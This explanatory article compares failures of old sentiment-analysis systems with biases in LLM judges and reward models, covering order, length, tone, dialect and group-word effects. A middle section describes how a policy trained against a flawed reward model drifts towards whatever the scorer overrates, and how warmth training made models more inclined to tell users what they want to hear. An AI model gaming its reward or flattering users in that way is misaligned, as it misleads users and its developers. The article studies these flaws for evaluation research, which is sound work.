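# Old sentiment analysis failures in language model judges and reward models

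## How did sentiment systems score text, and how do judges and reward models score it?

Sentiment analysis is the automatic scoring of text as positive or negative. It developed around 2000 through work on film and product reviews, and by 2019 Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling it as a service. Researchers documented many ways their systems went wrong. A system could score a review full of praise words as positive even though the reviewer disliked the film, or it could ignore the word "not".

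Language models now evaluate text too. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer, compare two answers or check an answer against criteria. A reward model learns from people's preferences to give an answer a single number, which developers use to train other models or to choose among their answers. Judging an answer is harder than working out whether a reviewer liked a film, since an answer can be well written and false. But both tasks involve reading text and returning a verdict, so judges and reward models may repeat the errors of older sentiment systems.

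### Lexicons

The simplest sentiment systems use a lexicon, a list that gives each word a positive or negative value, and add or average the values of the listed words they find in a text. *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis* (Taboada, Brooke and colleagues, 2011) describes one of the more careful examples, a program called SO-CAL. Its dictionaries hold about 5,000 words, nearly all ranked by hand from −5 to +5. "Masterpiece" has a value of 5, "inspire" 2, "delay" −1 and "monstrosity" −5.

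Other systems calculated the values automatically. In *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002), Turney measured how strongly each phrase in a review was associated with the word "excellent", subtracted its association with "poor", and averaged the results. The method classified 74% of 410 reviews correctly, but accuracy ranged from 84% for car reviews to only 66% for film reviews.

SO-CAL's dictionary gives "good" a score of +3. If the other words in "The acting is not good" score zero, a program that only looks up words and adds their scores gives the sentence +3, the same score as "The acting is good", and so counts a complaint as praise.

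To handle negation, SO-CAL looks backwards from "good" for a negating word and, if it finds one, moves the value four points towards the opposite sign, from +3 to −1. Taboada and colleagues found that simply flipping the sign, which would give −3, was too crude. "Excellent" is worth +5, so "not excellent" would score −5, the same as "atrocious", and hardly anyone means that by it. The choice between shifting and flipping matters more with "very", which SO-CAL treats as a 25% increase.

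| What the program does with "not" | "not good" | "not very good" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | +3 | +3.75 |
| Flips the sign | −3 | −3.75 |
| Shifts by 4 | −1 | −0.25 |

Neither repair is quite right, though the shift at least produces a mixed verdict where a speaker would usually mean one.

SO-CAL has several more patches like this. It scores "great" as zero in "This should have been a great movie", because "should" signals that the movie wasn't great. It increases the weight of negative expressions by 50%, because people tend to use positive language, which skews an uncorrected lexicon positive. It also gives repeated words less weight. The second "excellent" in a review counts for half its value and the third for a third, so a review that calls the film, the acting and the plot excellent scores about 9.2 points instead of the 15 a plain sum would give.

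### Classifiers that learn their own weights

Another approach was to have a program learn from examples instead of writing word lists by hand. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan first tested how well people's lists worked. They asked two graduate students to name words that mark a good or a bad film review, then counted those words in 1,400 reviews, half of them positive. The students' lists classified 58% and 64% of the reviews correctly, where guessing gives 50%. A third list, which the researchers wrote after looking at word counts in the data, reached 69%. It included "still" and the question mark, which people would be unlikely to think of unprompted.

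The trained classifiers did better. Each learned from reviews labeled with the reviewers' verdicts how much weight to give each of about 16,000 words. Using single words, they were 72.8% to 82.9% accurate, depending on the method, and the best result came from recording only whether a word appeared, not how many times. Pang and colleagues also tried to handle negation by tagging every word between a "not" and the next punctuation mark, so that a negated "good" counted as a separate word, but this helped very little.

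Such a classifier can learn odd associations. Taboada and colleagues describe an inspection of a film-review classifier with 85.1% accuracy, in which "writer", "plot" and "script" counted against a film while "flaws" counted in its favour. "2" and "tv" also counted against it, which makes some sense because sequels and television adaptations tend to get worse reviews, but nobody wanted the classifier to rely on that. The accuracy of classifiers of this type fell almost to chance when researchers applied them to another subject.

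Word counts also discard word order. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) had people label 215,154 phrases from 11,855 sentences. They then trained a neural network that scores a sentence by combining its parts according to the grammar, so "not" could change the score of the phrase it applies to. Accuracy on whole sentences rose from about 80% to 85.4%. In a small test of 21 positive sentences and their negations, the network correctly reversed its classification in 15 cases (71.4%), compared with 4 (19.0%) for a classifier that counted single words and word pairs.

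Five failures run through this literature:

- **Positive wording.** A text with many praise words scores as praise even where the author is building up to a disappointment, a pattern that Pang and colleagues named the "thwarted expectations" narrative.
- **Negation.** A program that misses or mishandles "not" gives "not good" some or all of the credit due to "good".
- **Sarcasm.** Where the words praise and the writer means the reverse, a program that adds up words takes the praise at face value.
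- **Hedging.** In "this movie could be one of the best of the season", a plain lexicon pays out the full value of "best", although the writer has promised much less.
- **Length.** A running total grows with the number of scored words, so a long or repetitive text can outscore a short one that expresses the same opinion.

Lexicon-based sentiment systems mishandle hedged text by ignoring the hedge, whereas the concern about judges and reward models is that they give text a lower score for hedging.

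### Language models as judges

LLM judges come in three main forms, and the differences matter because each leaves a different opening for error.

In single grading, the judge receives a question and one answer and returns a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt in which the judge writes out its reasoning, then rates the answer from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". The judge has to combine these three qualities into one integer, and the prompt doesn't specify how to weight them.

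In pairwise choice, the judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of this practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4's choices matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. But when they reversed the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Those models are long out of use, but the study's precaution of running every comparison in both orders and calling a contradiction a tie is still common. Zheng and colleagues also noted that scoring answers one at a time can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the judge is replaced, while pairwise choice becomes harder to scale because the number of possible pairs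 grows with the square of the number of models compared.

In rubric grading, the judge checks an answer against a list of separate criteria. In a template from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the judge receives the question, the answer and a single criterion, and outputs yes, part or no. A program then combines the verdicts into a weighted total. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used 7 to 20 criteria per question, which a language model wrote from a reference answer and labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

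Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the rubric score as a weighted sum of the verdicts on each criterion. A sentiment lexicon adds up word scores in the same way, and both methods can give the same total to texts with different strengths and weaknesses. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria: correct result, correct reasoning, clear layout and friendly tone. An answer that fails only on the result and one that fails only on tone both get 0.75. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, make this point generally and propose replacing the sum with a statistical model of the whole pattern of verdicts. Well-chosen weights also help. Unlike a lexicon, which scores words individually, the language model judging each criterion has the entire answer as input.

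Splitting the grade into narrow questions should reduce the influence of a judge's overall impression, but it does not eliminate it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) turned instructions such as "no commas" into yes-or-no criteria that a program could check exactly. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if they had written the answer themselves.

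### Reward models and the policies they train

A reward model is usually a language model with one extra output, a single score taken from the final token (the last word or word fragment) of the text, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Each training example contains a prompt, an answer that a person preferred and an answer that the person rejected, but no target score for either answer.

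To get from such choices to numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write rA and rB for the rewards of answers A and B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 would choose A. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and equal rewards give 0.50. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because only the difference counts. A reward of 2 therefore means nothing without another answer's reward to compare it with. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy and warns against reading it as an absolute measuring device.

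Training adjusts the model so that preferred answers get higher numbers than rejected ones. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. With rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Maximum entropy classification, one of the three methods that Pang and colleagues tried in 2002, is logistic regression under another name. The inputs have changed from the presence of single words to a large network's representation of a whole text, but the learning signal is still only a choice between two options, without the person's reasons.

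The person isn't always right either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that preference labels are judgments people make under time pressure and from unclear instructions, and that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

Developers then use the reward model to train a policy, the language model whose answers they want to improve. The policy writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Shan and Shao give the usual objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for drift.

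Optimising a policy against a reward model can greatly amplify a small flaw in the reward. Suppose a cheerful opening line adds 0.3 to the reward regardless of what follows. In a comparison between two otherwise equal answers, the cheerful one wins with probability 0.57, a bias that a casual check could miss. But the policy that exactly maximises the objective multiplies the odds of the cheerful version over the plain one by exp(0.3/β), which is exp(3), or about 20, when β is 0.1. Real training runs do not reach that optimum, so the figure indicates the direction of the effect better than its size. A lexicon misjudged reviews that were already written, and reviewers did not usually write with it in mind, but a policy's answers shift towards whatever its scorer overrates.

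Rubric scores can replace a reward model's score in training. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run that did this, using 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 criteria each. The mean score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Criteria on style, phrasing and format gained most, while some on content and facts remained unmet. The larger gains on style don't prove that the policy exploited its judge, because style may be easier to learn and the prompts did ask for it. The researchers also used the same held-out prompts to pick the best version of the policy, and their check with a second judge was inconclusive.

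### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in a single feature. If a scorer ought to ignore that feature, comparing its scores for the two texts shows whether it does. The sentences and negations of Socher and colleagues are close to minimal pairs.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made the idea systematic with CheckList, a testing method adapted from software engineering. Two of its test types apply directly to judges and reward models. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the score, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the score in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to the end of the tweet must not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Google's commercial system failed 20.8% of the location tests and 34.6% of the tests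 with added negative phrases, and the failure rates on some negation tests were far higher.

Neither test requires a correct score for the original text, only knowledge of how the two scores should relate. This was convenient for testing sentiment systems, but it is close to necessary for testing judges, because people mostly use judges where no answer key exists.

A judge grading correctness should give the same grade to "No, 91 is 7 times 13" as an answer to "Is 91 a prime number?" when "Great question!" is added at the front. This is an invariance test, and a judge that fails it is too sensitive to wording. The grade should fall when the answer is changed to "Yes, 91 is a prime number." If it doesn't, the judge is not sensitive enough to content. Researchers need both tests because a judge that gave every answer a 7 would pass every invariance test.

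Zheng and colleagues ran this kind of test on length. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded items in front of the original ones. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 2. As a control, they also showed the judges two identical answers, and the judges always declared a tie. This control matters because a judge can change its verdict from one run to the next on the same text. The verdict switch rate, the share of cases in which an added feature changes the verdict, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the verdict changes when nothing is added.

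### When has an old failure returned?

A changed score shows that an old failure has come back only if the two texts are a minimal pair, the feature that differs is irrelevant to what the judge is supposed to grade, and careful human graders do not react to it the same way.

Whether tone, hedging or length is irrelevant to an answer's quality depends on the task. "Great question!" has no bearing on whether 91 is prime, but warmth may be part of a good answer to a frightened patient. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with 48,562 rubric criteria, includes criteria on communication. Hedging is appropriate in a forecast but not in an answer about whether 91 is prime, and extra length helps if it adds explanation rather than repetition. If an experiment reports that a judge reacted to tone but not what the judge was told to grade, readers can conclude very little about whether the reaction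 was a mistake.

Pombal and colleagues faced the same difficulty in studying judges that prefer their own answers. A judge may rate its own answers highly because they are better, or because it rates all answers highly. The researchers therefore counted only cases in which the judge's verdict was more favourable than the correct one, and compared the rate for its own answers with the rate for answers from unrelated models. Bias toward cheerful or long answers can be measured the same way, by how much more often the judge wrongly passes a bad answer when the answer is cheerful or long.

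The condition about human graders is the hardest to meet, and many experiments skip it. If careful people also mark down an answer for a certain phrase, the scorer may have detected a real flaw that the experimenter overlooked. The graders need to be careful because people who supply preference data are often in a hurry, and if they and the judge both overrate confident prose, their scores will agree very well. GPT-4's 80% agreement with human voters could not have revealed a bias that the voters shared. Better evidence comes from graders with time, a reference answer and clear instructions, or from tasks where a program can check the result.

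Meeting all three conditions establishes only that a failure has the same symptom, not that it has the same cause. A plain lexicon gets "not good" wrong because "not" has no value in its list. A language model does process "not", so if it makes the same mistake, the cause must be something else, perhaps its training data. Rubric grading does add up scores, so it can fail for the same arithmetic reasons as a lexicon. In other cases the similarity may be superficial, and the same fix may not work. Dividing by the number of words corrects the length error in a lexicon's total, but a reward model that has learned from its training pairs to favour long answers has no such total to divide.

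## Does positive wording or a warm tone raise the score?

People use more positive words than negative ones, even when they are complaining. A reviewer might call a film's costumes excellent and its music good before calling the script atrocious. SO-CAL's dictionary scores these words +5, +3 and −5, so a plain sum is +3 and the program classifies the review as favourable. With SO-CAL's extra 50% weight on negative words, the total falls to +0.5.

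Reward models and LLM judges have no dictionary to reweight like this, but they could still overrate cheerful text. People who vote on chatbot answers tend to favour a positive tone. The evidence on the models is more mixed. Reward models score positive words high or low depending on the question, and LLM judges mark down emotional answers, including cheerful ones.

### Single words

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) read reward models almost as if they were lexicons. They had ten openly available reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This produced about 128,000 scores for each model based on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for each one based on Google's Gemma 2. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and all ranked high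 on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

One Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for murder and rape. A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest, and most of its lowest scores went to fragments of code.

The researchers then compared the scores with two sentiment lexicons, Bing, which labels words positive or negative, and AFINN, which rates them from −5 to +5. Positive words got higher rewards. The researchers also fitted one straight line to the positive words and another to the negative words. In eight of the ten models, the line for the positive words was steeper, meaning that one extra point of sentiment raised the reward more among positive words than among negative ones.

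None of this shows an error, because "love" is a sensible answer to the question and "murderers" isn't. A scorer that understood the question would also score positive words higher. Christian and colleagues therefore also asked for the worst thing ever. A lexicon gives each word one value regardless of the question, so it would have ranked "love" above "murderers" again. The reward models instead scored negative words higher. On average the slope was also steeper among the negative words, although only half of the models showed this individually. This is a directional expectation test of the kind Ribeiro and colleagues proposed for sentiment systems, and on the whole the reward models passed it.

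However, the reward models' scores on the "worst" question were not the exact reverse of their scores on the "best" question. Many tokens scored low on both, which makes sense for a fragment of code, and a few scored high on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own). Non-committal answers can therefore score well on either question.

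Reward models may also give negative answers lower scores even when the question calls for one. Christian and colleagues used a search algorithm to find high-scoring answers several tokens long. For one Gemma-based model, the best three-token answer it found scored 8.3 when the question asked for the best thing and 4.6 when it asked for the worst. The researchers suggest this may reflect a general avoidance of negative sentiment. The evidence is weak because rewards are comparable only between answers to the same question. A fairer measure is the distance between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each question. That distance was still larger for "best" (20.7) than for "worst" (17.1), but the result comes from a single model and a search that may have missed better answers.

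Comparing reward models with people helps show whether the models overrate warm words. The website EloEverything shows visitors two items from Wikipedia (things, people or concepts) and asks which they rank higher. Christian and colleagues collected 1.8 million of these choices from 12,515 users and had ten reward models score the same roughly 7,500 items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept. People ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. "Technology" was about 48th for people and 634th for the models. The models' top-ranked items were mostly emotional terms, such as "Hope", "Happiness" and "Unconditional love". Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first.

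Relative to these voters, the models lean towards warm abstractions. The comparison is loose, though, because the voters saw pictures, were free to express personal taste, and weren't chosen to represent the public. The questions also differ, and a person might well answer "Which do you rank higher?" with the universe and "What is the greatest?" with love.

Word frequency is a complication, as it was for lexicons. Common words tended to get higher rewards in all ten models for the "best" question, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". Positive words are more common than negative ones, so this pattern could just be an effect of sentiment. When the researchers held sentiment constant, the counts fell to two for "best" and five for "greatest", but rose to eight for "worst". Sentiment therefore accounted for most of the apparent frequency effect for "best". For "worst" it had obscured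 the effect, because common words are often positive and positive words are bad answers to that question. A preference for common words is odd in a reward model, which is meant to score how good an answer is, not how likely anyone is to write it.

The models also differ in which positive words they score highest. A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested the same ten models on 54 versions of the question, half asking for something good and half for something bad. It compared two lists of words that psychologists had compiled, one about individual achievement ("success", "freedom", "ability") and one about relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked the relationship words lower. The ten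 top-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models included, on average, five relationship words and no achievement words. For the Llama-based models, they included an average of 3.67 relationship words and 2.33 achievement words.

A sentiment lexicon would count both lists as positive, so a developer who tested a reward model only for a preference between positive and negative words would miss this difference. Yet the difference affects which kind of uplifting answer a policy learns to give.

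### Words for groups, and dialect

Reward models look most like lexicons in how they score words for groups of people. In the Llama-based model that put "freedom" first, "homosexuals" came second from last in the vocabulary. When Christian and colleagues searched for the lowest-scoring short answers in the Gemma-based model, "Jews" appeared for both the "greatest" and "worst" questions, so the word has, in effect, a fixed negative value. On EloEverything, people ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The researchers suspect that such words appear too often in the rejected answers of the training data, since those include a lot of hateful text.

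Sentiment systems had a related fault. In 2018 Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested 219 of them with the Equity Evaluation Corpus, 8,640 short English sentences in pairs that differ only in a name or noun indicating race or gender. Many of the systems consistently gave one group higher emotion scores than the other, mostly by small margins.

The reward-model results are more dramatic but less well controlled. Both "homosexuals" and "heterosexuals" would be strange answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The important question is whether the first scores lower than the second, and a list of the lowest-scoring tokens can't show that. The comparison with human rankings helps, though it has the weaknesses described above. A version of the Equity Evaluation Corpus for reward models, with complete answers that differ only in the group they mention, would be more informative than either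 the list or the comparison.

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a test closer to that design on LLM judges. They showed judges two answers with a note giving one assistant an identity, and the notes that affected verdicts most were "female" and "refugee". Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the test on five LLM judges from 2026 and added a control, a note that the assistant identifies as a software engineer. Some verdicts changed when the researchers just sent the same prompt again. The identity notes changed at most 2 in 100 more than that, and the software engineer note changed about as many. Any effect therefore seems to come from the presence of a note rather than the group it names. Lukassen and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the judges treat these groups fairly, because real text reveals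 identity through names, topics and dialect, and hardly ever through a label.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) examined dialect in *Rejected Dialects*. They took 1,843 items from RewardBench, each with a question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and used a program to translate all three texts into African American Language. The program changes grammar and spelling by fixed rules, which speakers of the dialect had checked in earlier research. The researchers then counted how often 17 reward models gave the preferred answer the higher score, before and after translation.

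All 17 models did worse on the translated items. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 in the worst cases, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. For example, when asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", a reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN. After translation, the question read "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and the model scored the answer with the PIN higher.

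Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same answer in African American Language and standard English. Every model scored the standard English version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But the results were mixed for 2,365 tweets and other texts that people had written in African American Language and human translators had put into standard English. Six models scored the standard English higher, nine scored the African American Language higher, and two showed no clear difference.

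In the earlier research, readers rated text from the program's spelling rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so part of the large effect may be a reaction to the program's output. The human-written texts have a different weakness, because they were not answers to anything and the reward models had to score them with an empty prompt. The fall in accuracy is more worrying because it means worse service for people who write in the dialect, but that result also depends on machine translation.

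### Human votes for cheerful answers

Scores for single words are weak evidence of how whole answers are scored, because an answer can be warm without containing an obviously positive word. The largest dataset on tone in whole answers comes from human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the answer they like better. Arena, the organisation behind the site, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the chatbots' side of each conversation into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and then calculated how often answers in each tone beat answers in the others.

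Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 64% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of 0.58, so a reward model that learned from these votes and could use only tone would score very positive answers that much higher than neutral ones. This is nearly twice the bonus for a cheerful opening line in the earlier example of a policy exploiting its reward.

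However, voters seem to like expressive answers, whether positive or negative, and to find neutral ones dull. Neutral answers lost to every tone except the mildly negative. Very negative answers, which a sentiment lexicon would rank last, beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena attributes the success of very negative answers to people who sometimes ask a chatbot to insult them, with prompts such as "Roast me", and then vote for the one that does it properly.

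These figures do not establish that tone caused the difference in votes, because nobody assigned the tones at random. A chatbot that writes cheerfully may also write better answers, and its users may ask different questions. Arena acknowledges this and tried to separate the influences with a regression that also includes length, formatting and the number of emojis. The advantage of a positive tone remained when Arena left out the formatting features. In the adjusted rankings, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. But the regression could not adjust for the accuracy of the answers, because Arena did not measure it.

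The tone labels are also open to doubt because they come from a language model, Gemini, and the question here is how well language models judge tone. Gemini was told to ignore the subject of the conversation and classify only the manner of the replies. If it sometimes labeled a reply positive because the reply was good, or negative because it brought bad news, the win rates would partly measure the quality or content of the replies instead of their tone.

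Even so, the votes are relevant to reward models, because developers train many reward models on choices like these.

### Emotional answers in front of LLM judges

Testing the effect of tone requires minimal pairs, meaning answers that differ only in tone. Ye and colleagues tried to produce these for CALM, a collection of tests for twelve biases in LLM judges. They had GPT-4-Turbo write two answers to each of a set of mathematics and science questions. Both answers reached the correct result, but one was clearer and more coherent, so a good judge should prefer it. GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote the answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with instructions to keep the content and length the same.

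Ye and colleagues reported how often six judges gave the same verdict after one answer was rewritten in an emotional tone. The rate ranged from 65% for Qwen2 to 80% for ChatGPT. When the judges saw the original prompts twice, they repeated at least 97% of their verdicts, so chance explains little of the changed verdicts. The judges penalized emotional answers. Their accuracy tended to fall when the better answer was rewritten and rise when the worse one was. Fear had the largest effect and cheerfulness the smallest.

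The judges in that study are now old, but Lukassen and colleagues ran the same items on current ones in October 2026. It matters a great deal whether the better or the worse answer has the tone, and they reported the results separately for each case. This table gives the share of verdicts in favour of the better answer, with the four tones combined.

| Judge | No added tone | Tone on the worse answer | Tone on the better answer |
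|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 99% | 38% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 99% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 99% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 99% | 27% |

For the five judges from 2026, the median falls from 97% to 30% when the better answer is emotional, and hardly changes when the worse answer is. The median 2026 judge kept 65% of its verdicts overall, but that figure hides the difference because it averages a condition in which almost nothing changes with one in which most verdicts flip.

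The newer judges are no better than GPT-4o at ignoring tone, but they are better at ignoring the order of the answers. Swapping the order used to change a large share of verdicts and now changes very few. Every judge is instructed to ignore the order and length of the answers, but the instructions don't mention tone. This can't fully explain the difference, since GPT-4o received the same instructions and still reacted to order.

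The 2026 judges kept 56% of their verdicts when the better answer was made cheerful, 25% when it was made sad, 24% when it was made fearful and 20% when it was made angry. Cheerfulness did the least damage, as it did in 2024, but the better answer still lost many of its wins.

In some of the test's comparisons, the cheerful answer was the worse one, so a judge that rewarded cheerfulness could have switched to it. The 2026 judges kept 98% of their verdicts in these cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge in the table, is the only one that showed any sign of the old failure. It chose the worse answer slightly more often when that answer had an emotional tone.

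A judge may lean slightly towards a cheerful answer without changing its choice. Lukassen and colleagues could check for this in eight typed decision models because this new kind of judge returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Making the better answer cheerful lowered the probability of choosing it by a median of 0.29, while making the worse answer cheerful did not change its probability. Most of these models already gave their choice a very high probability, so they may still have a slight preference for cheerful answers that only matters when two answers are nearly equal in quality. The tests contain no such pairs.

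Two other studies are consistent with these findings but add little precision. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, score single answers from 1 to 10. For each of 50 questions, they made 11 altered versions of the answer, including one with a more positive or emotional tone. Almost all kinds of alteration lowered the average score. But they used only questions where GPT-4o had already given the original answer a very high score. Its average for the originals was 9.12, so an alteration could raise that average by less than a point but lower it by about eight. This makes the test poorly suited to detecting a bonus for warmth.

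*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) applied the CALM tests to judges that generate text by refining all of it in parallel instead of writing it word by word. When the tone changed, these judges kept their verdicts about 4 percentage points more often than conventional judges did. This difference is small compared with the effects in the table.

### Did the judges react to tone or to clarity?

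LLM judges' lower scores for emotional answers may be reasonable, given how the rewritten answers are worded. One answer, about the total price of two cars, begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" before correctly arriving at $160. The judges' instructions were to consider helpfulness along with accuracy and four other qualities, and many people would call a patient explanation more helpful than an exasperated one. If so, the judge is right to give the angry answer a lower score.

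Another problem is that the better answer in these items is better only because it is clearer and more coherent, and an emotional rewrite can easily spoil both. If a fearful narrator keeps interrupting the arithmetic, the rewritten answer may become the less clear of the two, in which case the judge should change its verdict. Lukassen and colleagues point this out, and one of their results supports it. When the tone changed, the prompt an LLM judge was reading accounted for 90% of the variation in whether its verdict flipped. Some rewrites flipped nearly every judge and others almost none. This would happen if certain rewrites had damaged the answer, but also if all the judges shared the same bias and some rewrites were more emotional than others.

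Human graders could distinguish between these explanations, but neither study asked any to judge the rewritten pairs. The sentiment tests therefore don't meet any of the three conditions set out earlier, because the texts may differ in more than tone, tone may be relevant to helpfulness, and nobody knows how careful people would have voted. The size of the effect is well established, since two research groups got nearly the same figure for GPT-4o (70% and 69% of verdicts kept), but its interpretation is still open.

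The conflict with the Arena votes is also weaker than it appears. Arena's users chat about anything they like, and a positive tone there usually means a friendly and supportive one. CALM's answers are solutions to school mathematics and science problems, and GPT-4-Turbo added the cheerfulness on request. A person who enjoys enthusiasm in a conversation about holiday plans may find it tiresome in a solution to an equation. Voters and judges have so far rated different texts, and a study that gave both the same answers could show whether their preferences differ.

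### When should tone count?

Sometimes the user asks for a particular tone. A chatbot that responds to "Roast me" with gentle encouragement has failed at the task, and a judge that rewarded its positivity would repeat the error of lexicon-based sentiment analysis. In other cases the situation determines the tone. A condolence letter needs warmth, and a cheerful one would be worse than a neutral one. In both cases, the judge has to assess whether the tone suits the request, which is different from measuring how positive it is.

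People also differ in what they like. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested four LLM judges and two reward models with simulated users who prefer warm or cold, long or short, simple or difficult, and confident or unconfident answers. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that differed in these respects and in the values they express. The best models picked the right answer more than 99% of the time when given only the preferences that mattered for a pair, but less than 75% of the time when given the user's full profile. The 99% figure is inflated because the test included only conversations on which GPT-4.1 scored perfectly in that condition. Still, the results suggest that a judge can follow an instruction about tone when it stands alone, but has more trouble picking it out of a long description.

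Ghate and colleagues found that, without any information about the user, the models leaned towards long and confident answers. They do not list warmth among the main leanings. When one answer had the right values and the other had the right style, the models tended to choose the one with the right style. This is a reason not to let the judge decide how much tone counts. A rubric can set that weight by giving tone its own criterion.

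A bonus for warmth would do the most harm where the task is to check whether an answer is correct, particularly in training, where a policy would learn to be pleasant instead of right. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) gives some reason to worry about this, because models trained to answer more warmly became less reliable and more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. To confirm that the training had worked, the researchers measured how much more probable a text became after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". That measure depends on a text's manner and not its truth, so a reward based on it would not penalize a warm falsehood.

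These experiments do not show whether judges and reward models pass more wrong answers when the answers are warm. CALM's sentiment items cannot show it, because both answers in every pair are correct. As suggested earlier, testing this would require counting how many more wrong answers a judge passes when they are cheerful.

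## Do judges and reward models read negation correctly?

"91 is a prime number" and "91 is not a prime number" differ by one word, but only the second is true. A scorer that misses the "not" will give the false statement the score that the true one deserves. Sentiment systems never handled negation well, and recent language models still make mistakes on negated questions. Models that grade images also become less accurate when the grading question contains a negation. But even a small language model can compare simple affirmative and negated statements almost perfectly. There is little evidence on how well the judges and reward models that grade text handle negation.

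### Which words does a "not" apply to?

The scope of a negation is the part of the text it applies to. In "The plot is not good but the acting is excellent", the "not" applies to "good" but not to "excellent". A program therefore has to work out both which words the negation applies to and how it affects them.

Pang and colleagues adapted the tagging method they used on film reviews from Das and Chen (2001), who classified messages on stock-market discussion boards. Their version stops tagging at the first punctuation mark. The example sentence has none until the end, so the method would tag "excellent" as well as "good" and miss the praise for the acting, unless a comma came before "but".

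SO-CAL searches backward for a negation and can stop at the edge of the clause. Starting from "excellent", it stops at "but", so "excellent" keeps its value of +5, while "good" shifts to −1. The sentence scores +4, whereas a program that ignored the "not" would give it +8.

Mistakes about scope can matter more than the choice between flipping a word's sign and shifting its value:

| What the program does with "not" | Scope ends at "but" | Scope runs to the end of the sentence |
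|---|---|---|
| Flips the sign | +2 | −8 |
| Shifts by 4 | +4 | 0 |

No simple rule always identifies the scope of a negation. In "I don't think the acting is good", the "not" grammatically applies to "think", but the sentence is a complaint about the acting. "Not only is the acting good" contains "not" but isn't a complaint.

Ribeiro and colleagues included several negation tests in CheckList, and the commercial sentiment systems of 2020 did badly on them. These are the failure rates on three of the tests:

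| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated criticism, as in "The food is not poor", should not score as negative | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| The same when the negation comes at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
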